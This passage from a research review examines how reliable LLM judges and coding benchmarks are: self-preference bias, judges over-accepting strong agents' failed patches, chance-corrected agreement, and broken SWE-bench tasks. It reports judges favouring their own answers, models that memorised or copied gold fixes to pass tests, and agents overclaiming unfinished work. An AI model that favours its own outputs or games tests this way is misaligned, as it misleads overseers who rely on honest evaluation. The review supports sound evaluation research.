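The leniency term allows one judge to score all models higher than another judge does. The slope b measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ratings. The self-preference term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family term only to answers from other models in its family. In one illustration, b is 0.8 and self-preference is 0.25. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

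The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human scores warranted. The older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly than other models' answers, mainly because it gave its own low marks for faithfulness to the source. All the Claude and GPT judges favoured other models in their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of both Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

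These effects are small in absolute terms, but they can change which of two leading models ranks first. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o was only about 0.02, roughly the size of the self-preference.

The human ratings are the weak point. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, averaged only 0.28, although all three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time. Such a gap is common when nearly all the ratings are high. Noise in the ratings makes the estimated slope b too small, so the regression attributes too little of a judge's score to quality. If noise halves the slope, half of any real quality advantage in the judge's own answers is counted as self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noisy ratings can inflate their estimates. They also replaced the human scores with scores from models outside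 the judge's family and found much the same pattern, which makes it less likely that noise alone explains the result.

Models with different brand names can also be related, because developers often train a new model on text that an older model wrote, and the new model can pick up the older one's style. A judge can then favour a model that learned from the judge's own output or from that of a closely related model, a problem that Li and colleagues named "preference leakage" in 2025. The long-reasoning models in Chen and colleagues' experiment have Qwen and Llama in their names but learned from DeepSeek-R1. An evaluator who avoids judges from the same company could still choose DeepSeek-R1 to grade them.

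### Pairs that two other judges call equal

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to measure self-preference without answer keys or human ratings. If two answers are equally good, a judge that keeps choosing its own can't be choosing on merit. Twenty models answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval. Two benchmark judges, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The researchers averaged the scores and treated two answers to a question as equal if their averages were within 0.25 points of each other. The scoring cost $77.81, and they estimate that human ratings would have cost at least $5,000.

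Each of the 20 models then judged the equal pairs that included its own answer. It saw each pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if the model picked its own answer both times. For the baseline, the same model judged equal pairs from which its own answers were excluded, and one answer in each pair was designated the target:

self-preference = share of pairs in which it picks itself twice − share of baseline pairs in which it picks the target twice

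Yang and colleagues also tested each model's competence on 100 pairs of answers in which the benchmark judges scored one answer at least 2.5 points higher than the other. The last column below shows how often each model picked the higher-scored answer.

| Judge | Picks itself | Baseline | Self-preference | Picks the clearly better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
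| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 | 82% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.568 | 0.416 | +0.152 | 81% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | 0.271 | −0.151 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

Eight of the 20 models favoured themselves by a statistically significant margin, and nine favoured other models' answers over their own. A model's competence did not reliably predict whether it favoured itself. Of the 13 models that picked the clearly better answer at least 80% of the time, six favoured themselves, four disfavoured themselves and three were close to neutral. Across all 20, the correlation between competence and self-preference is about 0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

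Some of the competence scores look wrong. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are strong reasoning models, but they picked the clearly better answer only 51% and 55% of the time. The prompt told every judge to output only a single letter, which may have interfered with models that normally reason at length first. The results by question type are also unreliable, because two published tables give different values for the same models. For Qwen3-235B-Thinking on text-generation questions, one table gives 0.86 and the other 0.336.

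### How equal the equal pairs are

The method depends on the benchmark judges' scores, but the two judges often disagreed. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.66. In 51.6% of cases, their scores for the same answer differed by more than 0.25 points, the largest gap at which two answers count as equal. Averaging the scores removes some of this noise, but not any preference the judges share.

The definition of "equal" is also broad. Each model's answers could form at most 1,900 pairs with the other 19 models' answers, and 53% to 73% of these counted as equal. The answers may have been that similar, or the benchmark judges may have been unable to tell them apart.

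Yang and colleagues checked the pairings against human judgement. They chose 1,000 answers, favouring those with close scores, and three experts sorted them into groups of equal quality. The experts' groups and the benchmark scores agreed on whether two answers were equal in 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable for deliberately difficult cases, but the figure isn't corrected for chance agreement. It also doesn't show whether the errors favour particular models, which matters more than the number of errors.

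If both benchmark judges overrate Claude Sonnet 4.5, its answers would be paired as "equal" with answers that are actually better. Claude would then be right to reject its own answers, but the method would report this as a bias against itself. Yang and colleagues showed that the results for Claude and LongCat barely change when the 0.25-point limit is moved between 0 and 0.75, but the same two judges set the scores at every limit. They acknowledge that their measurements are relative to these judges. They also say that they excluded the benchmark judges' families from the test, but the 20 models include two Gemma models, and Google makes both Gemma and Gemini.

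The baseline has a separate problem. Yang and colleagues intend it to subtract general tastes, such as a liking for long answers, so that only a preference for the judge's own work remains. But their definition includes every baseline pair twice, with each answer taking a turn as the target. Whenever the judge chooses consistently, it picks the target in exactly one of the two turns. The baseline is therefore half the judge's rate of consistent choices, whatever its tastes are. (The published counts suggest that they used only a sample of these pairs, but a random sample has the same average.)

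A judge that always picks the answer with more headings, and whose own answers always have the most, would pick itself every time. It would score 1.0 against a baseline of 0.5, so the formula would give a self-preference of +0.5 even though authorship played no part. Evaluators would still want to know about this, since the judge does inflate its own model's results. But they can't tell from the figure whether a judge recognises its own work or just favours the style it writes in.

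### Judging one quality at a time

Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce self-preference by asking the judge which answer was better on each of the five qualities, rather than overall, and letting the majority decide. They expected this to stop a familiar style from influencing the whole judgement, and report that self-preference fell by 31.5% on average.

The 31.5% average drop in self-preference covers only four models, and LongCat-Flash-Chat's self-preference alone fell by 69.9%. If 31.5% is the mean of the four percentage drops, the other three models fell by about 19% on average. If it is the drop in the four models' mean self-preference, the other three fell by about 10%. The cause of the drop is also unclear. The published prompt lists the five questions but ends with an instruction to output a single letter, so the output doesn't contain five votes to count. The result supports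 trying a more detailed prompt, but it isn't evidence that separate votes reduce bias.

### Blind spots and outside verifiers

A judge can misjudge its own model's answers without favouring them. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had models attempt 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, eight times each and then choose among their own attempts. Because all the candidates came from the same model, self-preference couldn't affect the choice. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced at least one correct solution on 54.7% of the problems but selected a correct one on only 41.9%, which means it chose a wrong answer on 11 problems where it had a correct one.

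Jain calculates that when GPT-5.4-mini chose among eight attempts, it captured 36% of the possible gain over picking one at random, which implies that a single attempt was right about 35% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash captured 43%, so both lost most of the possible gain. Taking the most common answer didn't solve the problem either.

A verifier from another family is the obvious remedy for favouritism, but it may miss the same mistakes as the original model. Compared with letting the model choose for itself, a stronger verifier from the other family in Jain's experiment raised the share of correct selections by 3.5 percentage points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. These differences are three and two problems out of 86, too few to establish either effect.

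Chen and colleagues' larger experiment had a similar result. On MATH500, Llama 3.2 3B defended its own wrong answers 33% of the time, compared with 86% for Qwen2.5-72B. But when exactly one of two answers was correct, Llama identified it only 52% of the time, which is close to chance, while Qwen did so 92% of the time. Chen and colleagues recommend testing how well a model solves the tasks before using it to grade them. That test would rule out Llama 3.2 3B here, but it wouldn't detect mistakes that capable judges from different families share.

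## Judges validated on one set of outputs and used on another

Before trusting a judge, an evaluator can compare its verdicts with people's. In one of the first such comparisons, in 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on MT-Bench about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Judges have since become much better at questions with right and wrong answers. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers on subjects such as mathematics and programming, labelled for correctness rather than taste. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on it, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with 96.4% of the labels.

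Validation figures describe how a judge performed on a particular set of outputs. An evaluator who quotes them for a different system assumes, often wrongly, that the judge will make the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates.

### Ties and chance agreement

Norman and colleagues argue that even on the original outputs, raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than raw agreement for every judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had raw agreement of 85.1% and a kappa of 0.484. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. They estimate chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, which would give a judge with 85% raw agreement a kappa of 0.77. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 71%.

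Ties probably explain the rest. Raw agreement leaves out pairs the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Suppose the experts call 25 of 100 pairs a tie, and a judge that never declares ties picks the experts' winner in 85% of the other 75. Its raw agreement is 85%, but it agrees with the experts on only 64% of all 100 pairs, and its kappa is 0.42, which is within the range Norman and colleagues report.

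Results on RewardBench, which has no ties, support this reading. Mixtral 8x22B's raw agreement there was 85.2% and its kappa was 0.679, a gap of 17 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the same raw agreement on MT-Bench, but a gap of 37 points. So the correction for chance accounts for a bit less than half of the MT-Bench gap. Declaring a winner where people see a tie is a weakness in a judge, but it's different from guessing.

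Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96.4% raw agreement on JudgeBench may also exclude pairs that it judged a tie. If the two answers win equally often, its kappa of 0.841 corresponds to agreement on about 92% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher kappa, even though its raw agreement was slightly lower, at 95.6%.

### Different benchmarks, different rankings

The table gives results for five of the judges. Self-agreement is Krippendorff's alpha between repeated runs, and the last column shows how often a judge's verdict changed when the two answers swapped places.

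| Judge | Kappa on MT-Bench (rank) | Kappa on JudgeBench (rank) | Self-agreement, JudgeBench | Changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.978 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.974 | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.892 | 25.3% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.878 | 15.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 (18) | 0.289 (19) | 0.979 | 36.7% |

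Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Its MT-Bench rank meant little, because all 21 judges are within 13.5 points of kappa there and neighbouring ranks are less than a point apart on average. On JudgeBench the judges are spread over 60 points. Another difference is that MT-Bench measures agreement with people's preferences, while JudgeBench measures whether a judge can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. An evaluator who chose Llama 3.3 70B based on MT-Bench and used it to grade mathematics would have picked one of the worst of the 21 judges.

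Qwen 3 8B gave the same verdict almost every time it saw the same pair of answers in the same order, but swapping the answers changed more than a third of its verdicts. A judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect self-agreement, so Norman and colleagues recommend measuring both self-agreement and the effect of swapping the answers.

Their separate score for position bias is harder to interpret. They define it as the distance between one half and the share of comparisons that the first answer wins. Without ties, this can't exceed half the share of verdicts that change when the answers swap places. Swapping changed 18.9% of Qwen's verdicts on MT-Bench, which would limit its score to about 0.095, but the reported score was 0.192. They may have counted ties or used another scale.

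### Fourteen judges that rarely said no

A judge can also pass nearly everything without this showing in its agreement figures. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), a study led from the National University of Singapore, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged all the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and the labelling for five of those six took about 200 hours.

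Most of the judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Since only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, such a judge would still be right about 91% of the time. A program that passed everything would do slightly better, at 92.5%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16% of the valid feedback, more than any other judge. Jain and colleagues stress that judges overrate quality, but the largest error in their data was an underestimate of Qwen Coder Plus. The experts found 92.8% of its feedback valid, and the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%.

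### Correcting a score for known errors

The score that a judge produces depends on the true quality q (the share of outputs that are right) and the judge's two error rates:

score = q × sensitivity + (1 − q) × (1 − specificity)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25%, a system that is right half the time scores 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 85.5%. If an upgrade makes the system right 60% of the time, its score rises only to 87.6%. The judge multiplies every true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.21 here. This factor, called Youden's index or J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

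Solving the equation for q gives the correction:

q = (score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A score of 85.5% becomes (0.855 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21, which is 50%, the correct value. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect.

Dividing by J makes the correction fragile. Suppose the new version is no better than the old one, but its mistakes are a little harder to spot, so the judge's specificity drops from 25% to 20%. The raw score rises from 85.5% to 88%, an apparent improvement of 2.5 points. An evaluator who corrects the new score with the old specificity gets 62% and concludes that the system improved by 12 points. Dividing by J multiplies the error by almost five, and it does the same to sampling error.

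Jain and colleagues fit this equation to all their judges and systems at once, using the human labels to estimate the error rates. With five labelled systems, the average error on the sixth was 1.2 points. They describe this as twice as accurate as their best voting method, but they are comparing the regression's average error with the voting method's maximum error over all six systems, which was 2.8 points. A more informative baseline is to use no judge and guess that each system's quality equals the average of the other five. The average error of this baseline is only 2.3 points, because five of the six systems are between 92.8% and 95.4% valid. The regression still does better, but it assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every system, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption.

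### A fixed judge and 35 coding agents

Developers often use the same judge to compare a new version of an agent with the old one, on the theory that a constant judge makes the comparison fair. Li (2026) tested that assumption in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, using 35 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. All were built on a simple scaffold called mini-SWE-agent, but with different models and settings. For each of 250 issues, a judge saw the bug report and the agent's patch and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. Li compared these verdicts with the results of the benchmark's tests.

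Three judges completed the experiment. A fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped returning verdicts after 87.5% of the patches, so Li reports it separately. In the table, the middle columns are medians over the 35 agents, and the range gives the lowest and highest rates among those agents. The last two columns come from comparisons between versions, described below.

| Judge | False accepts (range) | False rejects | Error in version comparisons, raw | Error after correction with old rates |
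|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% (8–95%) | 10% | 3.3 points | 20.3 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 66% (10–90%) | 13% | 2.9 points | 21.8 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40% (2–69%) | 22% | 5.1 points | 16.5 points |

The judges accepted more of the failed patches when the agent was stronger. Stronger agents fail on different issues from weaker ones, so Li compared agents that had failed on the same issue. The judges still accepted a larger share of the failures from agents that resolved more issues (the rank correlations were 0.76 to 0.87), and the stronger half of the agents had false-accept rates 21 to 26 percentage points higher than the weaker half. In a follow-up on the same issues, eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands, showed the same pattern.

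A natural explanation is that a strong agent's wrong patches look more like correct ones. Li's data fit this but don't establish it. Persuasive summaries can't be the cause, because the judges saw only the patches. In a separate randomised test, adding the agent's closing message changed the false-accept rate by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

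### When an upgrade looks better than it is

Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions in advance, such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. With three judges, that made 60 comparisons. In eight, the judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement that the tests didn't confirm, and in three, the judge missed an improvement that the tests did confirm. In the tests, a high-effort successor to Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved a share of issues 0.4 percentage points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. GPT-5 mini's verdicts showed an improvement of 8.0 points for the same change, and GPT-6 Sol's showed an improvement of 9.6 points.

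Even so, the judges reached the wrong release decision in only 18% of comparisons, while Li's simulations would predict about 33% for equally inaccurate judges whose errors didn't depend on the agent. An inaccurate judge makes real improvements look smaller. Accepting more of the stronger version's failures makes them look larger, so the two errors partly cancel.

The correction formula removes only one of them. Let D be the true improvement, J the judge's index on the old version, and δ the change in score that comes from the shift in error rates. Li shows that:

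error of the raw comparison = δ − (1 − J) × D

error after correction with the old rates = δ / J

If J is 0.3, D is 5 points and δ is 6 points, the raw comparison is off by 2.5 points and the corrected one by 20. Li's average errors were similar, at 3.8 points before correction and 19.5 after it. The correction made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. In 35% of cases it produced an impossible success rate, below 0% or above 100%, which Li then set to the nearest limit. Noise accounts for part of the increase in error, but in simulations where error rates didn't shift, the correction multiplied the average error by only 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

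The size of the problem depends on the judge and the task. On the issues that Claude Opus 5.5 did complete, correction raised its error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points. With web-browsing agents and 15 existing evaluators, the error rose from 4.3 to 6.7.

On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, using GPT-6 Sol as the judge reversed the ranking of two models. GPT-4o scored 9 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on retail tasks under the benchmark's own check of the final database, but 17.8 points above it under GPT-6 Sol's verdicts. The written policy for these tasks forbids an agent to call a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule about seven times per successful conversation, while GPT-4o rarely did. GPT-6 Sol often cited the rule when it rejected Claude conversations that had passed the database check, which doesn't test for it. The judge was arguably right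 about the policy, but a developer who had validated the judge against the database check on GPT-4o's conversations would have had no warning of the reversal.

### How many labels a judge can save

The SWE-bench tests that Li used as ground truth are sometimes wrong. GPT-5.5, given the human fix and the tests, disagreed with the test result for 23% of a sample of patches that had failed the tests but that most of the judges had accepted, so some of the false accepts may be correct patches. These disagreements were no more common for strong agents than for weak ones, so they don't explain the link with capability, but no person has yet checked the patches. The judges couldn't run code, and a judge that could might make different mistakes.

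Li recommends using judges to decide which comparisons to examine further, then picking tasks at random and labelling each with the true result for both versions. Combining these labels with the judge's verdicts on the remaining tasks can give a slightly narrower estimate. With 80 labelled tasks from SWE-bench, adding the verdicts narrowed the 95% interval from 14.9 points to 14.2. Li calculates that to reliably detect a 5-point difference on future tasks, an evaluator would need about 778 labelled tasks without a judge and 613 with a better judge than the ones in the SWE-bench experiment.

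Some teams instead have the judge regrade a fixed set of labelled outputs from time to time. This can detect a change in the judge, but it can't show whether the judge handles a new agent's outputs differently, because the outputs in the set never change.

### Replacing the judge

A new judge model can also change a system's score when the system stays the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 on four sets of human judgements. Only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B brought a statistically robust gain in accuracy, and only on two of the four sets. On the other two, the 32B model was slightly less accurate than the 1.7B. None of the MiniMax upgrades made a significant difference.

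Two equally accurate judges can be wrong about different answers and so favour different systems. Judges can also score alike on one benchmark and differ widely on another. Norman and colleagues found that three generations of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) had almost the same kappa on MT-Bench, between 0.451 and 0.457, but kappas of 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench. A team that tested these upgrades only on MT-Bench would have concluded that the judge had hardly changed.

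### Asking the same judge again

Judges also vary from run to run. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's usual verdict for that pair, and it took 11 runs for a majority vote to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. These results are close to a worst case because Yagubyan, who ran the study, chose pairs of similar quality and used a temperature of 1 instead of zero. The order of the answers also changed at random between runs, so position bias adds to the apparent randomness. For the median pair, 4% to 6% of verdicts differed from the usual one.

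In later results, judges' consistency varies with the task. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on 50 pairs at a temperature of zero. The model gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the pairs, and the same system won overall every time. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified how honestly agents had reported unfinished work. It gave the same verdict eight times out of eight for 91% of 774 runs, and repeating the verdicts moved the main results by less than a point. Finding the step where an agent went wrong is harder. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), GPT-6 judges gave the same answer three times for most of 20 runs, but GPT-5.5 and the older o3 did so for only a minority.

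### Panels that share their mistakes

Repeated verdicts from one judge share its biases, so a panel of different judges should help more if their mistakes differ. Yang, Hou and Yang first took a majority vote over several answers from one model. Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons, rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, because its errors were almost perfectly correlated. Panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent.

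Jain and colleagues' 14 judges also missed the same mistakes, and about a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all of them. Rejecting an item when at least four judges voted against it worked better than requiring a majority, but it raised the share of invalid feedback caught only from 19% to 31%. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, the research group's own summary, reports a maximum error of 14.8 points for majority voting and 2.8 for the four-vote rule. The 14.8-point figure comes from data with many missing verdicts, and it fell to 4.8 after the researchers repaired the data.

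Unanimous verdicts can still be right most of the time, even when judges share mistakes. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested how judges assess risky behaviour by agents. Its five judges were unanimous on 86 of 243 cases, and 84 of those verdicts matched the reference label. The Singapore data help explain why. All 14 judges agreed in passing about 58% of the valid feedback and 26% of the invalid. With 7.5% of the feedback invalid, a unanimous pass would be right about 96% of the time, which is only slightly higher than the 92.5% of all feedback that was valid.

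According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), Ding (2026) concluded that agreement indicates correctness only under some conditions, and that models from different providers can make the same confident errors. In an extreme example from *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised judging model was confidently wrong on 83 items, and the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer on 82 of them. Agreement that strong may mean that some of the labels are wrong.

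Li's results suggest that a panel of judges helps when their biases differ, but not when they share the same bias. In τ-bench, some judges favoured Claude, while GPT-6 Sol favoured GPT-4o. Requiring three of four judges to accept a conversation cut the error in the retail comparison to 0.5 points. On SWE-bench, all the judges were too generous to strong agents, and a majority vote had an average error of 4.3 points, no better than the 3.8 points of a typical single judge.

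### Testing a judge on altered outputs

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, built an open-source tool that tests a judge on the task an evaluator plans to use it for (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026, *Judge Reliability Harness*). The evaluator supplies a sample of outputs and the grading rubric. A language model writes altered versions of the outputs, a second model checks that each alteration had the intended effect, and a person can accept, edit or reject each version. The judge then grades the altered versions, and the tool reports how often the judge's grades match the expected ones.

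The grade should stay the same when an answer is copied exactly, paraphrased, given extra blank lines or spaces, or made longer or shorter with the same content. Other alterations should change the grade. In the "label flip" test, the model rewrites a good answer so that it clearly violates the rubric, or a bad answer so that it clearly complies. For agents, the tool edits the record of a whole task to introduce or remove a violation. Another test, for graded scales, uses new answers written to deserve each score. Tests in which the grade should change are essential because a judge that passed every answer would do perfectly on the tests in which it should stay the same.

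Dev and colleagues tried four judges on each of four benchmarks and found none reliable on all four. On AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly graded 15 of 16 compliant records but only 11 of the 16 with an added violation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly graded 12 and 14. With so few cases, these differences could easily be due to chance. All the judges did worst on student essays scored from 1 to 6, but only an exact match counted as correct there, and GPT-4o's scores were off by just 0.23 points on average.

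Human reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 agent records that were meant to contain a violation, mainly because GPT-4o's safety training limited what it would write. The added violations may be easier to spot than the mistakes a capable agent makes by itself. Li's judges had the most trouble with the failures of the strongest agents, so a judge that passes RAND's tests still needs checking against labelled outputs from the version being evaluated.

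## SWE-bench and FrontierMath: tests and answer keys with errors

Li measured judges against the results of SWE-bench's tests, which assumes that the tests are mostly right. Tests and answer keys have the advantage over judges of giving the same verdict every time, whichever model wrote the answer. But people write them, and any mistakes they make produce wrong verdicts just as consistently.

### Tests written for one repair

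SWE-bench takes its tasks from repairs that programmers had already made to open-source projects. In such a repair, someone reports a problem (an issue), a contributor submits changed code and tests (a pull request), and the project's maintainers accept it. The issue becomes the task description, and the contributor's tests help determine whether a model's patch passes. The accepted code change is called the gold patch.

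The contributor wrote the new tests to check one change, with the finished code in front of them. The tests can call a new function by the name the contributor gave it, even if the issue never mentions that name. This causes no trouble in the original project, where only one repair has to pass. But a benchmark runs the same tests on many different repairs, and correct ones can fail because they don't match details like these.

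OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make a diagram program take account of type hints, which are notes showing what kind of value a variable holds. The accepted fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the test file imports it by name. If a model solves the problem without creating a function of that name, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file.

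A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, has the opposite mismatch. The description covers one bug in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic, but the pull request fixed three, and its tests check all three. A model that fixes only the described bug will fail. OpenAI called tests like Pylint's "narrow" and tests like SymPy's "wide".

### The problems that o3 kept failing

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove such faults. Engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original benchmark, and the company kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to errors in the benchmark, OpenAI examined 138 problems that o3, one of its reasoning models, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem,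 and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). By OpenAI's percentages, 49 had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests and 7 had other faults. The Decoder reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark, but OpenAI audited only problems that o3 struggled with, and sound problems are probably more common among the other 362. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, which is a minimum because some of the unaudited problems may have faults too.

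OpenAI's selection of problems also affected which faults it could find. The audit excluded problems that o3 passed every time, even though a model can pass a lenient test with an incomplete repair. The audit therefore provides a lot of evidence about false rejects but very little about false accepts, which are a serious problem in some agent tests.

Models can solve some of the 82 faulty problems. If all 82 were impossible, the maximum score would be 83.6%, and 80.9% would be close to perfect. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. A model might sometimes guess a name like `get_annotation`, but OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.2 had seen such details in training. In one task from Django, a web framework, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentions the parameter and roughly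 which Django version introduced it, information that appears in later release notes.

To check the extent of such contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for 15 turns, while a judge rated how much specific information they revealed. All three reproduced some of the original repairs or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out details of one task and its gold patch from the task's ID alone. GPT-5 had the gold patches and could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI used a second judge to check the strongest cases for leaks. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised, so the effect on scores is unknown.

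### SWE-Bench Pro: 200 broken tasks or 249

In February OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, whose longer tasks also come from the histories of real projects. It withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

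An automated filter checked the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one review, agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran the tests and searched each project's code for conventions that might settle an apparent ambiguity. After several independent rounds, a researcher read the agents' summaries and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five engineers examined each task and formed their own view before reading the filter's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

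OpenAI sorted the faults into four types, which do not all push scores the same way.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests enforce details that the description doesn't specify | Correct work fails |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests enforce a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer | Correct work fails |
| Misleading prompt | The description points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Work that follows the description fails |
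| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete work passes |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The task description specified one space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

### What the disagreement does to "about 30%"

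OpenAI reports that where the agents had assigned a fault type to a task, the engineers' labels overlapped with it 74% of the time. It gives no figure for how often the agents and engineers agreed on whether a task was broken at all. The Decoder describes the result more broadly, saying that the two groups agreed in 74% of cases.

The agents judged 200 of the 286 tasks broken and the engineers 249, so between 163 and 200 tasks must be on both lists. The two reviews therefore agreed on whether a task was broken in 57% to 83% of cases. OpenAI adds that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. This is hard to reconcile with the engineers' total of 249 out of 286, unless "flagged" here means the agents' 200 tasks. In that case, the engineers' list includes all 200 and agreement is 83%, for a kappa of about 0.51.

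Tasks judged broken in both reviews make up 22% to 27% of the benchmark, and tasks judged broken in at least one make up 34% to 39%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between these two ranges. A developer who deletes only clearly faulty tasks would get a noticeably different benchmark from one who keeps only clearly sound tasks.

Neither range allows for the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. If one in ten of those were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark. OpenAI describes no review of a random sample of unflagged tasks, which would have shown how many faults the filter missed. The filter probably missed more low-coverage tests than any other fault, because it relied partly on traces of failed attempts, and a test that accepts incomplete code produces fewer failures. Even among the flagged tasks, the agents chose low coverage as the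 main fault less often than the engineers did (4.1% of the benchmark compared with 9.4%), the largest difference for any fault type.

Models can also pass some broken tasks. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it failed about 144 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count, about 180 tasks had a main fault that should make correct work fail, so the model must have passed at least 36 of them. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or had access to the solutions. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June because some models copied the correct fix from the project's commit history.

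### An auditor with models on the leaderboard

OpenAI sells models that compete on both benchmarks, so it has an interest in how people regard the benchmarks. The Decoder noted after the February audit that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially open models. OpenAI's interest is easier to measure for SWE-Bench Pro. In Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 64 to 84 on the other tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a different test, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

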